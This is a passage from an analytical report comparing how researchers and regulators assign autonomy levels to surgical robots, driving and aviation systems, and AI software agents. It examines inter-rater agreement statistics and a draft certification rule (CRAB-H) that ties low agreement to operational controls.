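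The conflict is clearer for Senhance, because both descriptions concern one named product. FDA used the same sentence to say that Senhance was not a robot when it announced the product's clearance, whereas Lee and colleagues placed it at Level 2. These descriptions could both be right, since a surgeon can control every instrument while the camera moves automatically. Lee and colleagues also grouped each robot with its later versions, so they may have rated features that Senhance gained after clearance.

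Other papers also differ on how autonomous bone-removing robots are. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*, published in July 2026, puts dental robots that prepare the jawbone automatically at Level 2, because they perform a predefined task under continuous supervision. *Orthopedic surgical robotic systems in knee arthroplasty* calls ROBODOC, an earlier bone-milling robot, "fully autonomous", although the surgeon is expected to press an emergency stop if something goes wrong. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017) classed ROBODOC as supervised autonomy.

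| Machine | Label | Question behind the label |
|---|---|---|
| Dental implant robots | Level 2 | Does the robot carry out a task defined in advance? |
| TSolution One | Level 3 | Does the robot also propose the plan? |
| Active bone-milling robots in general | Level 4 | Does the machine alter the tissue? |
| ROBODOC | "Fully autonomous" | Does it run without the surgeon's manual input? |
| Robotically-assisted devices, in FDA's sense | No autonomy | Does the surgeon control the instruments directly? |

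These labels are not five ratings of one robot, because Gumbs and colleagues named a class of device and did not mention TSolution One. Their paper is a perspective article, not a rating study. The labels show that the scale can be read in different ways, but not how often assessors would choose each reading. The monitoring test gives a more consistent answer, because a surgeon who must watch the milling throughout is receiving assistance whether the robot is rated Level 2, 3 or 4.

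A robot's assigned level could matter a great deal if regulators adopted the scale. The FDA currently treats all the robots in Lee and colleagues' review as moderate-risk devices. Lee and colleagues mention speculation that robots at Levels 4 and 5 might be classed as high-risk, which would require the agency's most demanding form of approval. Under such a rule, Gumbs and colleagues' reading would put bone-milling robots already on the market into the high-risk class, but Lee and colleagues' would not.

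### AquaBeam and the surgeon's contours

AquaBeam treats an enlarged prostate. The surgeon uses ultrasound images to mark the tissue to remove, and a motorized nozzle then cuts it with a jet of saline. AquaBeam and TSolution One both remove tissue automatically according to a plan made for the patient, but Lee and colleagues put AquaBeam one autonomy level lower.

Giving the two robots different autonomy levels is defensible if the surgeon makes the plan for AquaBeam and software makes it for TSolution One. FDA (2024), the summary for a later AquaBeam model, supports the first condition by describing the planning of angle, depth and profile as manual. Support for the second is weaker, because the maker's summary for TSolution One also gives the surgeon a large part in planning. If surgeons make the plan for both robots, both belong at Level 2.

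In *At the cutting edge*, Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025) use the same scale, cite Lee and colleagues' review and repeat its counts, but give AquaBeam as an example of Level 3. They describe Level 2 robots as "enhancers" of a surgeon's skill and Level 3 robots as "performers" that carry out procedures without direct real-time control. They also say the surgeon defines AquaBeam's angle, depth and contours. Khanna and colleagues therefore seem to agree with Lee and colleagues about how the machine works, but to differ over which feature sets its level.

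The AquaBeam labels are stronger evidence of inconsistency than the bone-milling labels because they concern the same named robot and the same version of the scale. However, they are only one pair, and Khanna and colleagues mention AquaBeam as an illustration in a short overview.

The definition of Level 3 may be changing as papers restate it. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* (January 2026) repeats Lee and colleagues' percentages but defines Level 3 as performing entire tasks under a surgeon's oversight, without mentioning who proposes the plan. It also describes the cleared Level 3 robots as capable of tasks such as suturing, whereas Lee and colleagues' three examples mill bone, take biopsies and harvest hair. An assessor who learned the scale from this article could reasonably put AquaBeam at Level 3.

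Some of the disagreement may also be about facts. *Minimally invasive treatments for benign prostatic hyperplasia*, another 2026 article, says that AquaBeam's planning unit generates a three-dimensional surgical plan from the ultrasound. That would support Level 3 on Lee and colleagues' criterion, but it is hard to reconcile with the manual planning in FDA's document. The most recent clearance summary, FDA (2026), describes the nozzle's motion as "driven by a motor system, controlled by the user", which doesn't settle the level either, because an assessor could emphasize the motor or the user's control.

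Different names for the same treatment can suggest different autonomy levels. *Roadmap to Autonomous Surgery* (2022) lists ablation as an example of Level 2 and resection as an example of Level 4. AquaBeam's maker calls the procedure "Aquablation", while FDA clears the robot for the "resection and removal" of prostate tissue.

The criteria can also rank two robots in opposite orders. Lee and colleagues rank Mona Lisa above AquaBeam because Mona Lisa proposes the biopsy plan. They describe it as positioning the needle guide automatically. If a doctor then pushes the needle in, Gumbs and colleagues' test would rank AquaBeam higher, because AquaBeam cuts the tissue itself. A weighted kappa assumes that raters use the same ordered scale and differ only in where they place a system on it, which would not be true here.

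### An optional planning feature

AquaBeam's successor, HYDROS, received clearance in August 2024, after Lee and colleagues finished their searches. According to the FDA, it has an optional AI feature that outlines the prostate, locates the nozzle and places four treatment landmarks. The surgeon can adjust the landmarks or plan manually. Medical Device Network describes the feature as proposing an optimal treatment plan.

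If four adjustable landmarks count as a plan, HYDROS could be at Level 3 while AquaBeam stays at Level 2, even though both cut with a waterjet in much the same way. A stricter assessor could keep HYDROS at Level 2, because Lee and colleagues expect a Level 3 robot to offer various strategies and keep updating them. The surgeon's duty under the monitoring test would be the same at either level.

The level also depends on whether the robot is classified as a whole or by phase of the procedure. Lee and colleagues classify a robot by its highest capability, so the optional feature would count even in a hospital that never switched it on. *Autonomous Navigation for Robot-assisted Intraluminal and Endovascular Procedures* (2023) favours building up a classification from the phases of a procedure, since these can be at different levels. HYDROS might then be at Level 3 for planning and Level 2 for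 cutting.

*In vitro development of the Autonomous Colonoscope Robot System (ACRS)*, published in June 2026, gave an autonomy level to each trial of a robot that steered a colonoscope through a training model. A trial was rated Level 4 if the robot finished by itself and Level 3 if a person had to help where the AI failed to make a decision. The researchers acknowledged departing from the original definition. Their labels usefully record how well the robot did on each attempt, but the same robot with the same software can move up or down a level between attempts. J3016 rules this out by tying the level to the design.

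### Disagreement at the bottom of the scale

Researchers assign different autonomy levels to robots like the da Vinci, which repeats a surgeon's hand movements inside the patient, although nobody claims that it acts alone. Lee and colleagues place the da Vinci at Level 1, which in their scheme means that the surgeon controls the system entirely. *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* places such robots at Level 0, along with traditional surgery, and *Roadmap to Autonomous Surgery* also places remotely operated surgery there.

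An assessor using either of those versions could rate many of Lee and colleagues' 42 Level 1 robots one level lower. This would greatly reduce measured agreement even if assessors agreed on what the robots do, but it wouldn't affect the boundary between assistance and delegation. Anyone comparing ratings would first have to check that the raters used the same version.

A study in which raters used the same text could still be misleading. Suppose a second rater accepted 47 of Lee and colleagues' 49 labels but moved TSolution One to Level 4 and AquaBeam to Level 3. The two sets of ratings would agree 96% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.84, which meets Krippendorff's standard for definite conclusions. Yet they would agree on only five of the seven robots above Level 1. A study could show this by reporting those robots separately and asking each rater who generated, selected, executed and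 monitored the plan. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* similarly argues that published reports should have separate entries for what the robot does, what the AI recommends, how far the work proceeds without input, and who has authority over it.

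## Studies that measured agreement between raters

Lee and colleagues rated the AquaBeam surgical robot Level 2, while another review using the same scale rated it Level 3. Researchers have to measure agreement between raters to find out how common such conflicts are. Most of the figures below come from studies of software assistants. They show how consistently raters apply similar scales, but not how consistently they would apply J3016, EASA's levels or the American Medical Association's categories.

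### Medical devices and driving

In *How machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making*, Lyell, Coiera and colleagues (2021) screened 137 candidates for medical devices that used machine learning, that the FDA had approved by February 2020, and that clinicians would use for clinical tasks or decisions. They recorded each device's task, inputs, output and method, then assigned it a level of autonomy and identified the stage of human information processing it automated.

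The scale had three levels. Macquarie University's project page *How machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making* describes general practitioners who can refer patients to a specialist without interpreting the retinal photographs themselves. This is the same division of work as in CPT code 92229.

The paper's abstract gives no rate of agreement between assessors.

Two driving studies measured agreement on related judgements rather than on levels. In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025), three people rated activations of automatic emergency braking, and all three gave the same rating to more than two-thirds of them. They worked from overhead replays that showed vehicles as boxes, with no view from the driver's seat, and the researchers thought video might have improved agreement.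 Raters can therefore disagree because their material lacks information they need, even if the scale is clear.

In *Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness* (2018), raters scored how ready drivers were to take control in each two-second segment of video. The researchers measured both consistency, meaning whether raters' scores rose and fell together, and absolute agreement, meaning whether the scores were the same. They then rescaled the scores to remove the effect of strict and lenient raters. Rescaling makes sense for training a computer to recognize an inattentive driver, but a regulator can't rescale automation levels. If one assessor always chose one level higher than another, their ratings would be perfectly consistent but never agree, and the first would place above the boundary every system that the second placed just below it.

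In aviation, the SESAR and EASA documents discussed earlier contain definitions and worked examples, but no trial in which independent assessors classified the same functions.

### Four studies of software assistants

Studies of software assistants give more direct figures. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues rated how much people delegated to an AI agent while working (*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, 2026). Shao, Zope and colleagues asked experts how much human involvement various jobs need (*Future of Work with AI Agents*, 2025). Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues classified what software developers wrote about the autonomy they would accept (*You Shall Not Pass!*, 2026). In their pilot, Cihon and colleagues assessed autonomy from program code.

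| Study | What the raters labelled | Material | Raters | Scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Delegation in 20 work sessions | Recordings, transcripts and prompts | Two authors | Five levels | 50% exact, 100% within one level, weighted kappa 0.65 |
| Shao and colleagues | Human involvement that 844 tasks need | Task descriptions | 52 AI experts, at least two per task | Same five levels | Krippendorff's alpha 0.51 |
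| Cihon and colleagues | Autonomy of ten agent applications | Program code | Three researchers | Three levels for each of five attributes | Fleiss' kappa 0.64 |
| Choudhuri and colleagues | Autonomy that developers would accept | Written answers from 67 developers | Two researchers | Five levels, plus labels between levels | Weighted kappa 0.94 |

In the study by Ma and colleagues, 20 professionals at a large technology company had 30 minutes to use an AI coding agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave. Two authors independently gave each session a level from H1, where the agent handles the task alone, to H5, where the person is fully involved throughout. They chose the same level for ten sessions and neighbouring levels for the other ten. With only 20 sessions, the true rate of exact agreement could plausibly be between about 30% and 70%.

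The weighted kappa of 0.65 looks better than the 50% exact agreement because quadratic weighting treats a one-level disagreement as minor. Kappa also depends on how widely the sessions were spread across the levels. Ten one-level disagreements in 20 sessions give an average penalty of 0.5, so a kappa of 0.65 implies that the average penalty expected by chance was about 1.43. If the sessions had been spread evenly across all five levels, the chance penalty would have been 4, and the same ten disagreements would have given a kappa of 0.88.

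Shao and colleagues used the same five levels for a harder judgement. Their experts read descriptions of tasks, such as a credit analyst analysing financial statements to judge the risk of a loan, and estimated how much human involvement each task would need with current AI. Experts who understood the scale in the same way could therefore still disagree because they had different views of the technology. Their alpha was 0.511, well below the 0.67 that Krippendorff requires for even tentative conclusions. Alpha was only slightly higher, at 0.539, when the experts rated how far AI could automate the same tasks.

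Shao and colleagues also arranged additional reviews to keep the standard deviation of the ratings for each task at 1 or less. If the alpha includes ratings from those reviews, the experts' initial agreement was probably lower.

The wording of the levels may have contributed to the disagreement, because the scale combines how much a person does with whether the person is necessary. At H2 the agent needs "minimal human input for optimal performance", and at H4 it "requires human input to successfully complete the task". An agent might prepare a whole loan assessment but be unable to submit it until an analyst clicks a button. The click is minimal input, which suggests H2, but the agent cannot finish without it, which suggests H4.

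Cihon and colleagues worked with material that does not change between readings, and they had explicit signs to look for. One was a setting that determines whether an agent always consults a person, consults one only about when to stop, or never does. Each value of the setting corresponds to one of their three levels. Even so, kappa for human involvement was only 0.65.

One reason may be that an application can contain several agents with different settings. For example, one agent might consult the user while running others that never do. Kappa was 0.67 for how the agents' interactions are organized. It was 0.60 for the environment they run in, where a restricted program might still reach other systems through an outside service. It was 0.47 for observability, because users may learn nothing from a log that helps a developer.

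The kappa of 0.65 for human involvement in this pilot and the kappa of 0.65 for delegation in Ma and colleagues' study don't represent the same degree of agreement, because only the second counts near misses as partial agreement. Without partial agreement, Ma and colleagues' kappa would be much lower, because the raters gave the same rating to only half of the sessions.

### Explicit rules and written answers

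Choudhuri and colleagues reported 0.94, far higher than the other results. They asked developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in their work and what they didn't want it to handle. After screening, 448 developers and 1,535 answers about particular tasks remained. The study's scale, adapted from one by Endsley and Kiris, runs from no AI at L1 to full automation at L5. At L3, the AI's work takes effect only after the developer approves it, and at L4 the AI proceeds unless the developer vetoes it.

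A fixed series of tests assigns each answer to a level. The tests check for listed words and phrases that refuse AI, limit it to suggestions, require approval or allow a veto, and the first match determines the level. The tests for refusal and approval come before those for greater autonomy, so a developer who wants AI to write code but insists on reviewing it is at L3, even if the rest of the answer is enthusiastic about AI.

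Three language models from different companies applied the tests to all the answers, and a majority vote decided each label. Two researchers then independently re-coded the answers of 67 developers. One of them had not helped develop the tests or seen the word lists during that work. Weighted kappa was 0.94 between the researchers, and 0.95 and 0.92 between each of them and the models' majority label. Krippendorff's alpha for all three sets of labels was 0.93.

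Explicit rules probably explain part of this result, but Cihon and colleagues also had explicit signs to look for and reached agreement of only 0.65 on human involvement. The rules may work better for the developers' answers because the answers often state the criterion. A developer who writes "I want to approve every change" has almost named the level, whereas a program's settings can conflict and raters have to interpret a work session.

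In Ma and colleagues' study, two authors agreed on half of the delegation levels, but on 91.2% of 80 decisions (kappa 0.84) about how each person planned, implemented and reviewed the work, and whether the session ended in a finished product or in understanding. The general difficulty of rating behaviour therefore doesn't fully explain their disagreement about delegation. An observer can see someone paste the whole assignment into a prompt, but to assign a delegation level, the observer has to weigh that paste against everything else the person did in half an hour. The comparison is imperfect because the authors had developed the workflow categories from the same 20 sessions.

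Choudhuri and colleagues had a similar advantage because they finalized their word lists using the full set of answers. Agreement might be lower on answers from another company, where developers could express approval in ways the lists don't include.

The borderline labels also make agreement easier. If an answer lets the AI act but doesn't mention approval or a veto, the tests place it between L3 and L4. About 8% of answers received a label between two levels. Using these labels is more honest than guessing, but it leaves open whether some answers describe assisted or delegated operation, which a regulator would eventually have to decide for a product.

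Choudhuri and colleagues counted each borderline answer at the lower level in the overall distribution, and reported that 26% would let AI proceed without required approval. That figure would be about 34% if every borderline answer had been between L3 and L4 and had meant L4. The counting rule must have had a smaller effect than this, because some borderline answers were between other levels.

None of these studies separates the effect of explicit rules from the effect of rating written material. An experiment could do so by giving one group of raters fixed tests and another group only the names of the levels. Each group would rate recordings of work sessions and, separately, the participants' written descriptions of the same sessions. If the tests improved agreement as much for the recordings as for the descriptions, the rules would account for most of the agreement.

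High agreement about written answers would not show what people do. Ma and colleagues asked participants which level best described the role of AI agents in their usual work, then compared the answers with the levels observed in the study. According to the published counts, only five of the 20 participants gave an answer that matched their observed level. One designer chose H4, where the human leads, but sent only two prompts in the session, and the researchers rated the session H2.

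None of the eight participants with the most data science expertise stated a level of involvement that matched the observed one. Three overstated their involvement and five understated it, so the differences nearly cancelled out and the stated levels were only 0.12 lower on average. Some participants may have described their usual work accurately but worked differently in the study because the task was unfamiliar.

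The observed levels seem to capture something real. People who were more involved finished less of the task (a correlation of −0.59) and understood their results better (0.73). Labels that are sometimes one level out can be good enough to find such a pattern across a group, but they are less suitable for deciding whether a particular product needs a human supervisor.

Independence also matters when software suggests the labels. Ma and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.88 between a language model's scores for the participants' work and the scores after a human had checked and corrected them. The checker could see the model's score and reasoning first, so the figure partly measures how often people leave a suggested score unchanged. An agency that used AI to propose autonomy levels would need some assessors to work without seeing the proposals.

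### Agreement at the boundary

Ma and colleagues call people at H3 or above "hands-on" and the rest "hands-off". Shao and colleagues divide the levels at the same point, associating H1 and H2 with automation and H3 to H5 with AI that augments human work. This division serves the same purpose in their schemes as the boundary between SAE Levels 2 and 3 does in driving, although it is not based on the monitoring test. Ma and colleagues report agreement for the five levels but not for the two groups.

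The agreement figures for the five levels can't be used to calculate how often raters agree on which side of the boundary between H2 and H3 a case falls. Suppose two raters label 20 cases, match exactly on ten and differ by one level on the other ten. They agree on the side of the boundary for ten cases (50%) if all ten disagreements are between H2 and H3, for 15 (75%) if five are, and for all 20 (100%) if none are.

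The table gives invented ratings for the two extremes. In both, each rater puts two cases at H1, seven at H2, eight at H3 and three at H4, and the disagreements are evenly divided between the two directions.

| | All disagreements cross the boundary | No disagreement crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 2 at H1, 2 at H2, 3 at H3, 3 at H4 | 5 at H2, 5 at H3 |
| One-level disagreements | 10 between H2 and H3 | 4 between H1 and H2, 6 between H3 and H4 |
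| Exact agreement | 50% | 50% |
| Agreement within one level | 100% | 100% |
| Weighted kappa for the levels | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Agreement on the side of the boundary | 50% | 100% |
| Kappa for the side of the boundary | −0.01 | 1 |

The usual statistics are the same for both sets of disagreements, and close to those that Ma and colleagues reported. Yet raters with the first set agree on who is hands-on no more often than expected by chance, while raters with the second set always agree on it. Unweighted kappa for the levels doesn't distinguish the two sets either, since it is 0.27 for both.

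A much higher weighted kappa can also leave agreement at the boundary uncertain. If ratings covered five levels evenly, a weighted kappa of 0.94 would allow 24% of cases to be rated one level apart. If all those disagreements were between L3 and L4, raters would place 76% of cases on the same side of the boundary between approval and veto, with a kappa of only 0.50 for that distinction. This is a worst case, not an estimate for Choudhuri and colleagues' study, but their methods section doesn't report agreement at that boundary, which would be needed to rule it out.

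Studies should therefore report agreement at the boundary separately. Publishing the full table of paired ratings would let readers calculate agreement at any boundary, which matters because different rules can divide the same scale in different places. For example, one regulator might draw the line between suggestions and action, and another between approval and veto.

Studies also need enough cases next to the boundary to report them separately. In Shao and colleagues' survey of 1,500 workers, H3 was the level workers most often wanted in 45.2% of occupations, which suggests such cases could be common in practice.

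### CRAB-H and minimum reliability

Measured agreement is more useful if a scheme specifies what happens when agreement is too low. *CRAB-H* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes such a rule for certifying healthcare robots. Eide and Holt work for Wybe Labs, which develops governance tools for autonomous systems, and describe the paper as a draft for peer review. Evaluators would rate a robot's capabilities, such as planning or detecting distress, rather than how autonomous it is, but the rule could be adapted to levels of autonomy.

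CRAB-H compares a robot's capabilities with the requirements of a particular task. Delivering a meal requires less than helping a patient from a bed into a wheelchair. A robot must meet the requirement for every critical capability that the scheme certifies, so excellent navigation can't make up for poor fall detection.

Evaluators must also agree well enough for their ratings to count. Agreement is measured by weighted kappa for two evaluators and by Krippendorff's alpha for more than two. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be at least 0.80 for capabilities that are critical to safety or dignity and 0.70 for others, so a high score from too few cases doesn't qualify.

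If agreement about a capability is too low, CRAB-H excludes it from certification and makes the robot's use conditional on operational controls, such as human supervision, restricted locations or compulsory escalation. Eide and Holt use the example of preserving a patient's dignity during a wheelchair transfer, a capability for which they give a weighted kappa of 0.58 (confidence interval 0.41 to 0.75), which fails the test. The operator would then need written dignity policies, standards of behaviour for staff, human supervision of this aspect of every transfer, and a way to report concerns.

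The kappa of 0.58 isn't reliable evidence about real evaluators. Eide and Holt introduce it with the word "suppose" but later say their kappa values come from a pilot study. They also say they still need a full reliability study with at least three evaluators and five task profiles.

The main merit of CRAB-H is that poor agreement between raters would limit what the robot may do. In the schemes for driving, aviation and clinical software discussed earlier, an uncertain classification usually becomes a single official label, and nobody learns how uncertain it was. The point estimates of agreement from Ma and colleagues, Shao and colleagues and Cihon and colleagues would all fall below even CRAB-H's 0.70 minimum, so a regulator applying this rule to their scales would have to rely on operational controls.

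Using the lower confidence limit is prudent but requires larger samples. When two evaluators make pass-or-fail judgements and the cases are evenly divided, the usual large-sample formula requires about 73 cases to establish a kappa of at least 0.80 if the observed kappa is 0.90, and about 430 if it is 0.85. If only one case in ten is a failure, even an observed kappa of 0.90 requires about 210. Samples of these sizes are practical for written descriptions or video clips, but less so for physical trials with a robot.

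Eide and Holt's own minimum amounts of evidence are much smaller, such as at least 15 simulated incidents for fall detection. If evaluators passed about half of 15 cases and failed the rest, a single disagreement would bring the lower limit down to about 0.61. The draft is also inconsistent about the number of evaluators, requiring at least three for safety-critical capabilities in general but only two for detecting a patient's distress.

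Eide and Holt recommend reporting Krippendorff's alpha and the raw tables alongside kappa, because rare outcomes affect kappa. The tables would help more, because rare outcomes affect alpha in much the same way.

A more serious problem is that the test for agreement uses the whole scale, but certification depends on whether a robot scores 4 out of 4 for fall detection. Evaluators could have a high weighted kappa even if most of their disagreements were between 3 and 4. The minimum level of agreement should therefore apply to the pass-or-fail decision, with agreement on the full scale reported as additional information.

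The rule could also reward ambiguous tests. A robot fails certification if evaluators agree that it is inadequate at a critical capability, but if they can't agree, it may still be used under operational controls. A maker with a weak product might therefore prefer a vague test to a clear one. An authority could reduce this incentive by checking each test's reliability on a varied set of robots beforehand, instead of letting each maker's own evaluation determine whether the capability needs certification.

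Operational controls also have drawbacks. A hospital that must supervise every wheelchair transfer may save little labour, and staff may stop watching closely after hundreds of successful transfers. Moving a capability out of certification replaces a doubtful judgement about the robot with an assumption about its supervisors. That assumption also needs evidence, including evidence on whether inspectors agree that the supervision is taking place.

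An aviation authority could apply the same idea to the airliner taxiing system that EASA describes. If assessors couldn't agree whether the crew may do other work until the system alerts them, the authority could require the crew to keep watching. The system would then be assisted because of that requirement, even though the assessors still disagreed about its design. This default is cautious, but it would protect passengers only if the crew could watch effectively while the system taxied the aircraft.
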